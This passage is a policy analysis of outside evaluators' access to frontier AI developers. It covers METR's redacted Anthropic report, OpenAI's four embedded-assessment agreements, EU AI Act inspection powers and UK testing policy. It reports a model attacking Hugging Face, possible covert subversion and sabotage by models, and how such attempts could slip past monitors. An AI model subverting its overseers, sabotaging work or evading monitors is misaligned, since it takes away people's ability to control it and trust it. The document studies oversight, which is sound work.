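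The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It discloses that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

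Anthropic has a serious reason here, since a detailed account of how a company uses AI to speed up research would help its rivals do the same. But that reason also applies to much of what outsiders would most like to know about automated research. A minister who reads the report learns what METR thinks and roughly what kind of evidence is missing, and has to trust METR for the rest.

### OpenAI's four agreements

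On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses the internal workings of models. Each has a different task:

| Assessor | Subject | Length | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Four months, six people | Two public reports, after redaction |
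| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; OpenAI's monitors | Unclear | Public findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | Public report on released models only, after redaction |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Unclear | Mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may get checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on the task. This is much more access than a normal pre-release test involves. METR, for instance, can look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed during one run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run.

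UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Apollo can study the code, data, rewards and available reasoning traces from training, and can query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI limits this access to agreed claims, models and periods. It may withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it makes OpenAI look bad. Apollo will have trouble checking whether OpenAI keeps that promise, because it can't examine the withheld material.

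Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is most restrictive about staff interviews. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

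Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the pilot's terms. Transluce's staff will have raw reasoning traces from a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and a large number of transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, although OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI also approves each person on the team.

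Transluce says that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. It also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public report will therefore contain no results on the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face, even though Transluce will have examined at least one internal-only model. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

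### Criticism and OpenAI's reply

These terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Her comments appear in the NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

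The Hugging Face attack shows why her criticism matters. An assessor who could search staff messages might have found the warning signs that one team saw in late May but didn't get across to OpenAI's leaders. An assessor who could speak only to people chosen by managers might never have met that team, even if the managers acted in good faith, because they didn't know the team had anything important to say.

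Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators after the attack, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI had fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. He therefore has a grievance, but he also knows from his work as technical contact what the evaluators had needed.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. It adds that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

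OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

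This is a fair defence of a pilot, but it doesn't answer the complaint that Altman promised more. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI linked the programme to its White House commitments without mentioning the September promise. He thinks the programme plausibly meets the commitments but clearly doesn't meet the promise. He still welcomes it, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to let anyone in. He is least impressed by Goodfire's part, which he likens to contract work for OpenAI.

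### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states another objection in its title and discusses how to ensure that evaluators' access produces useful results. This was difficult in METR's work at Anthropic, where much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it.

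Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that AI has doubled the speed of a company's research, then learns from company records that engineers are producing three times as much code as a year ago. Because AI also writes longer code, such a rise might have a 60% chance of occurring if research speed had doubled and a 50% chance if it hadn't. The evaluator's estimate should then rise only to 23%. The records would be weak evidence of faster research even if they were among the company's most closely guarded secrets.

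The amount of material is another obstacle. If a company has ten million transcripts of internal use, and ten of them contain a sabotage attempt by a model, a team that reads 100,000 at random has a 90% chance of missing all ten, even with access to everything. AI systems can read the whole set, and even if they recognise only half of the attempts, they will almost certainly catch at least one, provided their misses are independent. If every attempt uses the same trick and it fools the AI systems, all ten may go unnoticed.

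The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack faced this problem. Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site over three visits. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The team had at most 18 person-days on site. Apollo's six people will have roughly 500 over four months, so they can check far more by hand.

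Apollo proposes to make the work manageable by testing specific claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that developers state what they believe about safety and that evaluators try to verify or disprove it in public. In the OpenAI pilot there are four such claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their overseers
- strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion
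- models have not attempted subversion during internal use
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable

A claim of this kind gives the evaluator something specific to test. One clear attempt at sabotage, for example, would disprove the claim about internal use. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings barely affect the developer's decisions.

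Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for this. She points out that companies don't usually make structured claims that anyone can cleanly verify, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to pass it. She wants the underlying evidence to be public so that standards don't have to rest on judgements nobody else can examine.

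The two positions overlap, since Apollo also wants public reports, but they differ over redactions. A trusted evaluator's verdict is quite useful even when the evidence is redacted, provided evaluators can reliably settle the claim. But if experts would interpret the same evidence differently, the verdict depends heavily on who examined it. METR's uncertainty at Anthropic suggests that Cotra's worry is justified for now.

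More access won't remove the ordinary limits of testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, said that results become less accurate as testers move from single models to systems of several agents.

### What reaches a government

An embedded evaluator can give a government whatever it gives the public: its conclusions, the evidence left unredacted, and an account of what the developer withheld. This is more than UK AISI or CAISI could get from a pre-release test. For example, an institute could ask Anthropic specifically about METR's doubt over Anthropic's early warning threshold.

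The public terms offer governments little else. Under Transluce's agreement, the unredacted report goes to a committee of OpenAI's own foundation, and the agreement names no government recipient. There is no public documentation of whether METR or Apollo may share redacted material with an institute in confidence, or warn one about an urgent danger before publication. An evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement would normally need the developer's permission to do either.

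The restrictions are most limiting on the subjects an institute knows least about, which are unreleased models, training methods and computing resources. Developers are also most anxious to protect evidence on these subjects. A minister who reads a redacted report can learn that such evidence affected the conclusion, but not what to do about it. A government body with security-cleared staff could handle the full version.

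Governments also depend on the evaluators' choice of questions. Apollo, METR and Transluce mostly study whether models act against their developers' wishes. An institute that wants to know whether a model could help a state attack a power grid will still have to test that itself.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU AI Act gives the Commission powers that don't depend on a developer's invitation. Under Article 91, it can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over the technical documentation it must keep under the Act, and any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. This could plausibly include an embedded evaluator's unredacted report, if the developer has a copy and the report is relevant to its duties under the Act.

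Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if documents aren't enough or if it wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must give reasons and set a deadline. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the Commission an alert.

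The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has comparable powers.

Source code shows how a developer trains and runs a model, but the model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which Article 92 doesn't mention. The article doesn't mention helpful-only versions or raw reasoning traces either. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" probably covers all three, though a developer could spend months contesting that.

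The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission would therefore have more trouble reaching a research prototype, such as the main attacker of Hugging Face, than a model on sale in Europe. The Code of Practice narrows this gap because its signatories are expected to manage the risks of internal use.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. There is no record of whether it has since used its power to demand access to a model. ENISA's testing of Mythos 5, the best-known European access that autumn, followed months of talks, which looks more like negotiation than a legal order. The power may still have helped, since a company has more reason to agree to a request when it knows officials can demand access.

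Even if the Commission inspected a model, UK AISI and CAISI might not learn the results. The Act protects trade secrets and allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that guarantees confidentiality. UK AISI isn't a regulator, so it might not qualify even with such an agreement.

American authorities can also use the courts. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to produce internal records that no voluntary agreement covers, but it does so long after the events and for the purposes of the case.

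### The Code's standard of access

The Code of Practice deals with a different relationship. It tells developers what to give the outside evaluators they work with, including the 20 business days for most evaluations, and says that access must be "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues explain that this may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. They propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and match one to each phrase:

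| Level | What the evaluator gets | Matching phrase in the Code | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | Best practice | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | The state of the art | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | More innovative | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

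AL3 might also suit a case where technical tools can protect the developer's secrets during white-box testing.

On this interpretation, a developer could meet the Code's standard with black-box access and very little information, because "best practice" is one of the permitted options. That would be a weak requirement for a model much more capable than its predecessor. Charnock and colleagues suggest deeper access for larger jumps in capability, which would fix this, but that is their own view of the Code and doesn't bind the Commission. They also expect the standards to change. If arrangements such as METR's at Anthropic become common, regulators could reasonably expect more as best practice.

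The levels also combine access to the model with information about it, but real arrangements don't always pair the two as the levels do. METR has broad access to Anthropic's internal systems, which suggests that it at least has substantial information about the models. But whether it can read the models' activations or fine-tune them is undocumented. A regulator would need to ask about model access and information separately, since strength in one could mask weakness in the other.

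### Britain's position on statutory testing

Britain has considered giving its institute's testing a basis in law. Before it won the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that month repeated the aim in more cautious terms. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding.

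The government's stated position has since moved towards having existing regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and UK AISI's tests have remained voluntary. Relying on existing regulators suits a tool that a hospital or bank has bought, because a regulator already supervises the buyer. It works much less well for frontier testing, because no sector's regulator is responsible for finding out whether an unreleased model can break into networks, or what a developer's agents are doing on its own servers.

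Supporters of the voluntary approach can point to what UK AISI has obtained through it, including raw reasoning traces and models with filters disabled. A law might lead companies to supply only what it required. It could also become outdated quickly, since a statute written in 2023 would have been unlikely to mention reasoning traces.

The loss of access in autumn 2026 is the strongest argument for a law requiring testing, though a law would not necessarily have prevented it. If Britain had made testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to choose between a British legal duty and a request from the White House, and might have delayed their British launch. Ministers would at least have known that no new model could go on sale in Britain untested.

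### The three routes compared

The table shows what each route has provided or could provide. "Undocumented" means that there is no clear public evidence either way.

| | Voluntary testing by UK AISI and CAISI | Embedded evaluation | Inspection by the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Undocumented for closed models | Goodfire analyses internals at OpenAI; otherwise undocumented | Not named in the Act; use undocumented |
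| Safeguards off | Often, for both institutes | Undocumented | Not named in the Act; use undocumented |
| Reasoning traces | Varies by developer and model | Raw traces for Transluce; available training traces for Apollo; undocumented for METR at Anthropic | Not named in the Act; use undocumented |
| Time | Days to weeks before release, and longer after it | Six weeks for Transluce; four months for Apollo; otherwise undocumented | The Commission sets a deadline for access; length of testing undocumented |
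| Internal use | Little, apart from tests of some developers' monitors | Broad at Anthropic; selected models and training runs at OpenAI | Limited before a model goes on the market |
| Freedom to report | Institutes share findings with government; terms for publication largely undocumented | Public reports, subject to the developer's redactions | Can lead to orders and fines; trade secrets stay confidential |

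On current evidence, the institutes are still better than the embedded evaluators at testing dangerous abilities with safeguards off, while the evaluators learn more about internal use. The Commission has the strongest rights but the least experience of using them. A government that wanted to combine these strengths could start by asking developers to let its institute receive the evaluators' unredacted reports. OpenAI has already agreed to let one body outside its management read Transluce's unredacted reports. An institute that received the same copy would learn about internal-only models without sending staff to the developer's offices, but it would also have to protect secrets that several governments would like to steal.
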